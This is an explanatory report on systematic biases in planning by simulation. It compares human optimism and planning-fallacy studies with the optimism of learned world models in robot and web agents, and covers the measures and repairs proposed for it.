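# Systematic biases in planning by internal simulation, in people and in AI agents

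## How people and machines plan by simulating outcomes

Internal simulation means predicting the results of possible actions before taking any of them. People use it to pick a route, a job or a chess move. Many AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal, use it too. A robot's controller may predict what the camera will show after each of several arm movements, and a web agent may describe in words what a page will look like after a click. People make systematic errors in these predictions, such as expecting a renovation to finish sooner than it does. In recent years engineers have built agents with learned simulators, and these agents make some errors that a psychologist would recognise. It is less clear whether they make them for the same reasons. This matters because a fix aimed at one cause may do nothing about another.

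### The planning loop

Suppose a person has to catch a nine o'clock train and is still at home at 8:20. The person thinks of three ways to reach the station, by bus, bicycle or taxi, and imagines how each would go. The bus comes at 8:25 and takes 25 minutes, which leaves ten to spare. The bicycle takes half an hour and means sitting on the train in wet clothes. The taxi is quickest but costs twenty pounds. Ten minutes seems enough and the bus is cheap, so the person walks to the stop. If no bus has come by 8:35, the person plans again from the new situation, with fewer options left.

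To plan by simulation, a person or machine proposes some actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results, chooses an action, takes it, observes what happens and repeats the process. The planner is the part of an agent that proposes courses of action, has them simulated and picks one. The world model is the learned part that makes the predictions. A rollout is one simulated sequence of actions and results. A person goes through these steps in seconds, without noticing where one ends and the next begins. In software, the steps are often separate components, so an engineer can replace one of them, or feed it known inputs, to find out which step produced a mistake.

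*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the following terms. The state *s* is the situation, such as where a person is, what time it is and where the buses are. The action *a* is what the agent does. A transition model, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state s′ after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Agents seldom see the whole state (someone at a bus stop can't see a bus stuck three streets away), so they have to work from the history of what they have seen and done. A policy is a rule that turns this history and the task into an action or into probabilities over actions.

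Scoring needs a number. Each step brings a reward r, and the return adds the rewards up:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return.

"World model" is used loosely in much of the literature. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) contrast a narrow sense, a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, with a broad one that covers almost any general-purpose simulator. The narrow sense is the useful one for planning. A video generator that continues a scene plausibly, but in the same way whatever the agent does, can't help the agent choose an action.

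### People

The modern form of the idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it. Current research describes this process as search through a tree of possible futures. In their review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out that the tree grows far too fast for anyone to search it all. With K options at each of N decisions there are K^N sequences, so four options at each of ten decisions give more than a million. Simulation is also slow. One set of brain recordings suggests that conscious step-by-step thinking takes about 800 milliseconds per simulated state, although other recordings show sequences with only 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps.

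Much of human planning therefore consists of shortcuts. People simplify the problem before they start, look a few steps ahead, and then fall back on habit or a general feeling about the position. They also prune, meaning they stop considering branches that look unpromising. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues discuss, participants moved through a network of choices in which each move won or lost something, and the best route required accepting large losses for later gains. People considered several branches but cut the unpromising ones. Pruning can bias planning against routes that begin badly, because a planner that abandons a branch at the first heavy loss never discovers the gains that follow.

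In 4-in-a-row, a larger variant of tic-tac-toe, stronger players plan further ahead and overlook fewer features of the board. These findings are indirect because researchers cannot observe planning itself, so they fit a computational model to people's choices and infer the process from the fit. Some behaviour that looks like simulation could come from a sophisticated kind of habit learning.

One experiment in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) tested memory by showing 100 participants pairs of scenes that looked almost identical. In each scene, a ball fell towards a teleporter. In one, it struck the entrance and reappeared elsewhere. In the other, the entrance and exit had swapped places, and the ball dropped straight through. People remembered different objects from the two scenes, depending on what they had needed to simulate. This suggests that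 the mind builds its model piece by piece during the simulation, including only what the simulation requires.

### Agents with learned world models

Programs that plan with a learned model go back at least to Richard Sutton's Dyna of 1991, where *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) begins its account of the field. Much current work starts from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which split an agent into three parts. A vision network with about 4.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compressed each video frame into a short code. A memory network with about 420,000 parameters took that code and the agent's action and predicted a probability distribution over the next code. A controller with 867 parameters chose the action. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 runs of random driving in a car-racing game. The controller averaged 632 points using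 the vision code alone and 906 when it also used the memory network's internal state, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game.

That car reacted to the memory network's predictions, much as a batter does, without planning in the full sense. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model's imitation of the game before moving it to the real one. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they made the imitation noisier to keep the controller from exploiting its flaws, an early case of model exploitation.

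The Dreamer agents grew out of the same idea. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to do so from recordings, without interacting with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the agent's world model to predict recorded video, some of it labelled with the player's actions. They then added a policy that imitated the recordings and a predictor of reward. They improved the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) using only rollouts simulated by the world model, with a discount factor of 0.997, which halves a reward's weight about every 230 steps. The agent found diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000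 mouse and keyboard actions.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a program that searches ahead with its learned model while it plays. It reached superhuman strength at the three board games. According to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), the model predicts rewards, values and policies. Its internal rules can take any form that makes the search accurate. The model doesn't need to reproduce the board or the screen, so engineers have no picture of what it predicts.

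The effect of a simulator's error depends on when the simulator is used. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) distinguishes systems that consult predicted outcomes when they decide from systems, such as Dreamer, that train on imagined rollouts. When a system consults a flawed simulator to make decisions, the flaw makes those decisions worse, but the next real observation can expose it. A flaw in a simulator used for training becomes part of the learned policy, and the deployed agent may not run any simulation that someone could check.

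The newest kind of world model generates video. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* on 27 October. It renders an interactive world with sound from a text description or an image. In an early robotics trial, a language model writes a multi-step plan and Genie 4 renders the steps. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page also lists the model's limits: about a minute of continuous interaction, details that drift as the simulation runs, and trouble modelling several independent agents at once.

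Planning with such models is still reliable only over short horizons. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2.1, which predicts compressed codes for future frames, on sixteen robot tasks of 16 to 53 control steps. With five-step rollouts, the model reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones for only five to ten steps ahead. The planner rarely finished a task when it relied only on its own predictions after the first frame. Giving it real observations after each step helped a little, and giving it nearby subgoals helped most.

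### Language models that predict in text

A language model can serve as the world model without any video. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines an arrangement in which the agent selects an action and a language model predicts in text what the environment will return. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) follows the loop almost exactly. One model receives the task, the history and the current observation and lists several actions in order of preference. A world model predicts the next observation for each action, and a scoring step compares the predictions. If a prediction is unusable, the agent skips the scoring and takes its first preference.

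WebDreamer, a planner for web tasks, looks further ahead. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reran it from the released code. The planner simulates each of three candidate actions three times, which makes nine rollouts for every real action. Each simulation predicts what the action changes, proposes a next action, and repeats these steps up to a set horizon. A value function then scores the result. In this rerun, a single language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, proposed the actions, predicted their results and judged them.

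Other designs keep predicted results separate from real ones. In *Seer* (2026), which guides small research agents, a simulator predicts what each tool call would return, but the history the agent reasons from contains only the calls it executed and their real responses.

### Random error, bias, and where they enter

Averaging *n* independent rollouts shrinks a forecast's random error by a factor of √n, so nine rollouts cut it to a third, but averaging does not reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Suppose the person at the bus stop always predicts 25 minutes. If the journeys take 22, 29, 23 and 26 minutes, the errors cancel out. If they take 31, 34, 29 and 30 minutes, the average is 31, so the forecast is six minutes too short on average, and that bias stays the same however many rollouts the planner runs.

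Independent samples are also hard to get. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a method that samples many lines of reasoning from one language model, 40 in the original experiments, and takes the most common answer. It notes that the samples may share biases. If they do, their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Each step of the loop can introduce errors. The proposing step can miss the best option, as when the person at home never thought of asking a neighbour for a lift. Predictions can be biased towards success, omit unlikely events and other people's reactions, or become less accurate as each imagined step builds on the one before. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a robot's world model that engineers had adapted to a scene using only successful attempts. The model gave success-like predictions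 for 65 of 71 action sequences that in fact failed.

Scoring can fail even when the predictions are sound. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* reports that, in a rerun of WebDreamer, the original length limit cut off the value function's answer in about 10 to 16 per cent of samples, and each of those samples scored zero. Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds another error, because that estimate is often too high. This selection effect can turn purely random errors into optimism. An agent cannot discover a consistent error in its forecasts if it never compares them with the outcomes.

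### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring such errors requires separating two properties of a forecast, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70 per cent of the plans that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 per cent will succeed. Discrimination is the ability to rate plans that succeed higher than plans that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives this definition as a formula. A score of 0.5 means discrimination is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

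Three invented forecasters rate the same five plans.

| Plan | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | success | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | success | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 4 | failure | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 5 | failure | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Average forecast | 0.60 succeeded | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

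Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between plans. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast at the overall success rate is calibrated but doesn't indicate which cases will succeed. Forecaster B is too optimistic by 0.31 on average but ranks every success above every failure, so a planner could rely on it to pick the best option but not to decide whether to act at all. Forecaster C gets the average right and correctly orders every success–failure pair except plan 3 and plan 4, which is five of the six.

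In real systems too, confidence can move closer to the actual success rate without becoming much better at separating successes from failures, as measured by AUROC. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 decisions by the language model GPT-4.1. The raw probabilities averaged 0.973, which was 0.438 above the share of correct decisions. Rescaling them removed almost all of the excess but barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.644 to 0.623. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, against a success rate of 0.057 per step. According to the paper, much of that improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its AUROC on early steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

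Some planners produce no numerical estimates to calibrate. The robot planner in *World Action Planner* (2026) only ranks candidates against one another, so it can order them well and still give no warning that all of them will fail.

### Shared pattern and shared cause

A human bias transfers to machines in pattern if both make the same error, and in cause only if the same process produces the error in both. For example, a person who expects a bus journey to take 25 minutes may be too optimistic because they remember the smooth journeys, or because they want the bus to be quick. A robot's world model that learned from successful attempts is also too optimistic. The size and direction of these errors don't show whether the processes behind them have anything in common.

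A language model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it plans by simulating outcomes, even when the reasoning sounds human. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied models trained on tic-tac-toe. On one board, a model wrote that if one player took a certain square, the other would have to block. It chose an optimal move, but in the same text it miscounted the pieces and got the rows wrong. Looking ahead from that false description would have been unlikely to produce the best move, so the model may have chosen it some other way.

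Changing the suspected process and checking whether the error changes too gives better evidence. *World Models Dream of Success* comes close to such a test. The robot's world model at first predicted success in all 15 of the failing cases tested. Training on 24 more successful attempts left the count at 15, while training that included failures reduced it to 6. This suggests that the lack of failures in the earlier training data caused much of the error. A matching experiment on people would change which past attempts they recall before forecasting. If their optimism fell in the same way, the case for a shared cause would be stronger, though wishful thinking could still explain any optimism that remained.

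## Predicting success by default

### Best cases taken for realistic ones

When people describe how they realistically expect a task to go, they describe something close to the best case. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, studied 78 undergraduates who each had an assignment due within three weeks. Some students described the best case for completing it, some described the worst case, and the rest described how they would complete it (the realistic scenario). Raters who did not know which instructions each student had received scored the scenarios for optimism from 1 to 10. The realistic scenarios averaged 7.4, the best cases 8.5 and the worst cases 2.7. A typical worst case mentioned almost six problems, such as a computer crash, while the realistic scenarios mentioned about one problem for every two students.

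The students then predicted when they would really finish. Those who had just written a worst case gave about the same dates as the others. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it. None expected to miss it, but 20 per cent did. Psychologists call this underestimation of completion times the planning fallacy.

The students had some reason to ignore the worst cases, because both they and the raters found them less plausible. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore asked another group for three scenarios, each of which only had to differ from the ones before. The second and third scenarios contained more problems than the first, and their finishing dates were more accurate on average. Yet only the date from the first scenario helped predict a student's final forecast. In a third experiment, writing the worst case before the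 best case made no significant difference.

The last two experiments concerned tax returns. Students wrote a scenario that was either optimistic or pessimistic, and either plausible or implausible, and then predicted when they would file. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic scenario predicted filing 19.5 days before the deadline, against 11.9 days for an implausible one. For pessimistic scenarios, plausibility made no significant difference (14.0 and 15.8 days). Other students each read one of these scenarios and predicted when its writer would file. Unlike the writers, they took pessimistic scenarios seriously, predicting filing 6.4 days before the deadline, against 21.6 days for optimistic ones.

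Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work because they want it to go well. But the writers and readers also differed in what they knew. Inventing a pessimistic scenario taught the writers nothing new about their own taxes, whereas the readers had little else to go on. Newby-Clark and colleagues acknowledge this difference, though they think the readers had much of the relevant information. The readers' forecasts were inaccurate. Those who read pessimistic scenarios expected the writers to file their returns about six days before the deadline, but the writers filed them more than thirteen days before it.

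Another explanation, which doesn't involve wishes, is that people plan for success. *Backward planning*, a later study of completion times, gives this as a reason why people's scenarios favour positive possibilities. A description of how to finish an essay, for example, is a plan that lists the steps leading to that goal. In terms of the planning loop, someone who treats this plan as a prediction has proposed a course of action but has not simulated it.

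### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Imagining an outcome can make people judge it more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining the season had no apparent effect on predictions of the team's record. Also asking students to explain the outcome did not increase the effect of imagining it. Carroll proposed that people judge an event likely when they can imagine it easily, and that imagining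 it once makes it easier to imagine again.

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and then ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and search for information, in ways that favor the hypothesis over its alternatives. On Koehler's account, any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true should raise confidence in it. Planning looks like such a task, because someone working out how to catch the nine o'clock train starts by supposing that they catch it.

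Both accounts imply that imagining a bad outcome should make it seem more likely too, yet the worst-case scenarios didn't change the students' forecasts about their own assignments. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that perceived control explains the difference. A student can't decide an election, but may believe that they could borrow a friend's computer if their own broke. A personal stake doesn't seem to be enough on its own to keep forecasts unchanged. In an earlier study they discuss, explaining why a job search might go badly did change the forecasts of students about to look for jobs.

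### How much measured optimism is an artefact

Much of the best-known evidence for human optimism comes from a different method, in which people rate how likely they are to get, say, heart disease compared with the average person of their age and sex. The scale runs from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks differ, but across a whole population their mean must equal the average risk, so a mean answer below zero seems to show that people in general are too optimistic.

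Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all could produce this result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the point with lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in the United Kingdom get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6 per cent who will get the disease circle +3, the highest answer available. The other 94 per cent are at less risk than average and circle −1. The mean is

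0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would normally read as optimism. To bring the mean back to zero, the unlucky minority would have to answer more than +15, and the scale stops at 3.

A longer scale shrinks the effect, as one earlier experiment found, but doesn't solve the whole problem. A small sample is more likely to contain too few future patients than too many, which pushes the mean down further. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, which can make them look optimistic even when they overestimate their own risk. Suppose a disease strikes 5 per cent of people, but everyone believes the figure is 10 per cent. Each person can check for a warning sign, which is present in 80 per cent of those who will get the disease and 20 per cent of those who won't. People who combine this evidence correctly with their mistaken figure put their own risk at 31 per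 cent if they have the sign and 2.7 per cent if they don't. Only 23 per cent of people have the sign, so the average estimate of personal risk is 9.2 per cent, which is nearly twice the true figure but still below the 10 per cent they give for the average person.

The objection and real optimism lead to different predictions about very rare good events. Most people will never experience such an event, so the same arithmetic should make them look pessimistic about it, whereas optimists should overrate their chances. Harris and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people looked pessimistic about rare good events and optimistic about common ones. They then ran five studies that controlled for the artefacts and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

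Other researchers attribute the same pattern to egocentrism. They argue that people consider their own chances and give too little weight to everyone else's, so they judge a rare event less likely to happen to them than to others. That would be an error of judgement, but not wishful thinking. A review, *A primer on unrealistic optimism*, maintains that the phenomenon is common, though with well-established limits, and notes that researchers can measure it in several ways.

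The artefacts arise when people compare themselves with others and nobody checks what happens to them. Newby-Clark and colleagues compared each student's forecast with the date that student finished, so the objection does not apply to their result. Studies that compare forecasts with outcomes are therefore better evidence of human optimism in planning.

### World models that ignore a failing action

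A robot's world model has no stake in the outcome, so its optimism needs another explanation. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, offer one, along with a test for it. They define a world model's optimism bias as the share of failure-inducing actions for which it predicts success:

OB = E[Y(v, g)]

Here *v* is the video that the model predicts, *g* is the goal, and Y is 1 if the video shows the goal achieved and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers only actions that fail in reality. Yang and colleagues report 1 − OB as a percentage and call it failure preservation, so a higher score is better. Because OB is a rate, it is a narrower measure than the average gap between forecasts and outcomes. This report calls it the "optimism rate".

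Their explanation starts from the training data. Engineers who record robots at work mostly keep the successful demonstrations. A model trained on these sees a gripper, an apple and a crate, and the apple nearly always ends up in the crate. It can predict almost every recording from the first image alone, with little attention to what the robot's hand does. Yang and colleagues write the resulting prediction as a product:

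p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first factor is the success prior. The second is what the model has learned about the effect of the action. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of success, and the action, an early release of the grip, favours failure by 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9.9 to 1 in favour of success, so the model takes the early release into account but still gives an action that will fail a 91 per cent chance of success.

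To test for this, Yang and colleagues took action sequences that worked and altered them in six ways. One alteration halves the commands to the gripping hand from 40 per cent of the way through the task, another opens the hand while it is carrying the object, and another makes the arm overshoot. Some models take written instructions instead of motor commands, so the researchers described the failure to them in words, such as a robot gripping an apple with a force of only 0.1 newton. Each model generated one video for the original action and one for the altered action, both starting from the same image. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then compared seven pairs of frames from late in the two videos. The researchers counted the case as optimism if the object's situation looked the same in most of the pairs.

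The main results cover 12 configurations of robot world models and general video generators. Task completion is the percentage of ordinary instructions for which the predicted video shows the task done.

| Model | Size | Input | Task completion | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 2B | motor commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 2B | motor commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo | 14B | motor commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
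| DreamDojo-GR1 | 14B | motor commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2B | motor commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | motor commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| WAN 2.1 | 14B | text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| WAN 2.2 | 5B | text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | undisclosed | text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | undisclosed | text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | undisclosed | text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

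Nine of the 12 models preserved fewer than half of the failures in their predictions. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every ordinary task in its predictions but preserved only about a third of the failures, so a model that predicts good actions well may still be useless for rejecting bad ones. Larger size did not help in the DreamDojo family, where the 14-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion-parameter one.

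The label "GR1" marks models with extra training on demonstrations by the GR1 humanoid robot. For the smaller DreamDojo, this training raised task completion from 14 to 92 and lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1, as expected from the success prior. For the larger DreamDojo, however, the same training left failure preservation unchanged at 12.8.

Several features of the test make the exact scores uncertain. All but one are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 cases per model, so the fall from 48.7 to 23.1 would mean 9 preserved failures instead of 19. The automatic judge agreed with human labels in 87.8 per cent of clear cases, but it found only a third of Happy Horse's optimistic predictions, so that model's score may be too high. The test was also easier for models that take text, because the text stated the failure outright.

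The judge's test also differs slightly from the definition. It checks whether the two videos end alike, which is a good sign of false success only if the first video shows success. The smaller DreamDojo completed just 14 per cent of ordinary tasks before its extra training, so many of its pairs must have compared two failed videos, and the judge could have counted differences between them as preserved failures. Part of the later decline in its score may therefore reflect an initial score that was too high.

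Yang and colleagues reasoned that each alteration must make the task fail under correct physics, but they did not run the altered actions on a robot. Later experiments give reason to doubt their conclusion.

### Repairing a model with failures that happened

*World Models Dream of Success* applied the same six kinds of alteration to action sequences in simulated robot tasks, then executed them. Across a range of severities, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. On a real robot arm, tilting the wrist at the highest severity caused no failures in ten attempts. These results show that a bad-looking action can work, and that a model may be right to predict success for it. They don't show how many of Yang and colleagues' cases would have succeeded, because the robots, tasks and severity scales differ.

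The central step of CureWM, the repair method in that study, is executing the actions. The method starts with a successful demonstration and divides it into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing. It then alters the actions, at several severities, only from a chosen moment onwards. A simulator or a robot carries out each altered version from the original starting position, and the researchers label it by what happened. They keep both the failures and the successes, and continue training the released model on these recordings and its usual data, without changing its design or training objective.

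Each pair starts from the same situation so that a predictor can't fit the data well while ignoring the action. If the data show only one action in each situation, the situation determines the action, so any predictor that uses the action has a counterpart that ignores it and fits equally well. But if two recordings start from the same situation and one succeeds while the other fails, a predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 0.5, which gives a total logarithmic loss of −2 ln 0.5, or about 1.39, on the pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero, though this doesn't guarantee that a large neural network will learn to use it.

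The researchers tested the method on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a model that assigns each action sequence a value. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On 484 verified failures held out of the repair data, the model given extra training on the official data still predicted success 80 per cent of the time. Four separately trained CureWM models lowered this optimism rate to between 30 and 43 per cent. For the main CureWM model, AUROC rose from 0.495, no better than chance, to 0.743. Most of the original demonstrations behind these failures were in the official training data, so the test is weaker evidence about wholly new situations.

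The official data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 recordings, so a lack of failures can't fully explain the optimism. Repeating those failures more often during training left the optimism rate almost unchanged, at 78.3 per cent. The researchers also trained one model on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy and another on 140 failures built from demonstrations, with the same number for each task. The first model's value estimates were only 0.014 higher for successful actions than for failing ones, while the second's were 0.124 higher. Contrast between actions in the same situation seems to have helped, although the two sets also differed in the kinds of failure and their timing.

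The result carried over to a real robot arm that moved a cup. In two evaluations, a comparison model trained only on successes made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing sequences, and CureWM did so for 10. A prediction counted as success-like if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. Human raters, who watched videos from the first evaluation, judged 8 of 15 predictions successful for the comparison model and none of 15 for CureWM, where the image measure had counted 13 and 6. Both measures therefore showed fewer false predictions of success from CureWM, though they differed on the size of the effect. However, CureWM had also trained on more recordings than the comparison model (145 against 31), and repair with the cup task did not carry over to picking up a cube.

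### Why less optimism is not better prediction

A model that predicts failure for every action has an optimism rate of zero, but it is useless because it rejects good plans along with bad ones. The CureWM model came very close to this on LIBERO-10, one of the LIBERO suites. It wrongly predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of the failing sequences (about 9 of 359), but wrongly predicted failure for 99.4 per cent of the successful ones (about 329 of 331). Its AUROC was 0.493. The figures were nearly the same before the repair, so the repair did not cause this.

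The optimism rate counts only actions that fail, so it can't show on its own whether training has simply lowered every value. Checking for this also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of successful actions that the model expects to fail. If training simply lowers every value, the optimism rate falls and the false-alarm rate rises, but the ranking of the actions stays the same, and a planner that picks the highest value makes the same choice as before. The main CureWM model improved the ranking on the tasks it trained for, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 31 to 38 per cent.

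Wrong labels can produce the same appearance of progress. Marking all the altered sequences as failures, including 580 recordings of success, reduced the optimism rate on the training failures to 10.3 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent with correct labels. The mislabelled model had a lower rate because it had learned to assign low values to altered actions in general, and its average value for successful actions dropped to 0.147. Some planners subtract penalties for uncertainty from predicted returns. These penalties raise a similar question, since caution alone doesn't show which actions fail.

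Better prediction did not reliably make the robots act better either. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, one version of the repair quadrupled the gap between the values of original and altered actions, but the robot's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 attempts in 30 to 17. The same network predicted outcomes and chose actions, so recordings of failures gave it useful evidence about outcomes but also trained it to reproduce the failed actions. Leaving those actions out of the training objective recovered some of the lost performance, and so did longer training.

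### Conditioning on success

Optimism can also arise in a system that was trained on many failures and uses the action properly. In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, which turns planning into sequence prediction. It learns from recorded episodes to predict the action taken, given the situation and the return that followed. To use it, an operator enters a high return, and the network predicts what agents did in episodes that ended that well.

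Luck makes that question different from "what should an agent do to end this well?" Suppose a recorded agent chose each of two actions, one safe and one a gamble, 500 times.

| Action | Episodes | Returns | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 5 every time | 5 |
| Gamble | 500 | 10 in 100 episodes, 0 in 400 | 2 |

The safe action is better by 3 on average. Now ask for a return of 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent had gambled is

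P(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Every episode with a return of 10 was a gamble, so the network gambles every time it is asked for 10. Its average return is only 2, because the gamble wins 20 per cent of the time. The network doesn't account for those odds because it chooses its action on the condition that the return is 10, as if winning were part of the action.

Asking for 5 would have produced the safe action and a return of 5, so in this example a more ambitious request gives a worse result. A vaguer request, for any return of at least 5, helps only partly. The matching episodes are then 500 safe ones and 100 winning gambles, so the network gambles one time in six and averages 4.5. The problem doesn't arise in a world without chance, because an action that once led to 10 in a given situation always will.

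*You Can't Count on Luck* (Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba, 2022) describes this problem and proposes a remedy. The method groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group reveals nothing about how lucky it was, then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the example, all the gambles would fall into one group with an average return of 2, and the safe episodes into another with an average of 5. A request for the best available return would then lead to the safe action.

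Other researchers addressed the same problem in the same year. Adam Villaflor and colleagues trained one network to model the agent's choices and another to model the world's responses, then searched for choices that still worked under unfavourable responses. *Dichotomy of Control*, by Sherry Yang and colleagues, removed information about the environment's randomness from the signal used to specify which future the network should aim for. All three methods separate what the agent can choose from what it cannot control.

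A world model makes the same error if its engineers keep only the successful recordings. Suppose they discard every episode with a return below 5, and the remaining data contain 100 gambles that all pay 10. A model trained on these data predicts 10 for the gamble, and a planner that uses this prediction will gamble. The model clearly distinguishes the two actions, unlike one with a strong success prior, which ignores the action, but it overestimates the return of the gamble.

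Restoring the 400 losing gambles to the data corrects this world model, lowering its average prediction for the gamble from 10 to 2. It doesn't correct the decision transformer, which was trained on those losses from the start, because the operator's request for 10 excludes them. Koehler's account of explanation is similar because a person who assumes success and then looks for ways to reach it also excludes the losing cases, however many they remember. If people come to expect success this way, reminding them of past failures may not be enough, and they would also have to ask how often the same plan had failed.

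## What the simulation leaves out: rare events and other actors

### How a few rollouts miss a rare branch

Past failures are a poor guide when a plan seldom fails, because the planner may never have come across one. A rare branch is a possible course of events with low probability, which may carry a large gain or loss. Even a perfectly accurate world model produces such a branch only as often as it happens in reality. If the event has probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent rollouts all miss it is

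(1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each independent rollout, the chance that it never appears in 30 rollouts is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. The planner needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of seeing the event at least once, and 299 for a 95 per cent chance.

Suppose a plan gains 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 2,000 in the other one, while a safe alternative always gains 5. The risky plan's average return is

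0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1

so the safe plan is better by 15.1. A planner that runs 30 rollouts of the risky plan and averages their returns gets one of these results:

| Losses in 30 rollouts | Probability | Estimated return | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 10 | risky |
| 1 | 0.224 | −57 | safe |
| 2 | 0.033 | −124 | safe |
| 3 or more | 0.003 | −191 or lower | safe |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average −10.1, which is the true value, so the method is unbiased. Even so, a planner using it picks the wrong plan 74 per cent of the time. Most of the estimates are too high by about 20, and the rest are too low by 47 or more.

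Acting on the plan seldom reveals the mistake. If 100 planners each make this decision once, about 74 will choose the risky plan, and on average fewer than one of those 74 will suffer the loss. The rest of the 74 will gain 10, as their rollouts predicted.

By the same arithmetic, rollouts can miss rare gains. A plan that usually loses 10 but gains 2,000 one time in a hundred is worth taking, yet most sets of 30 rollouts show only the loss. Missing a rare branch makes a plan look too good only when the branch is bad.

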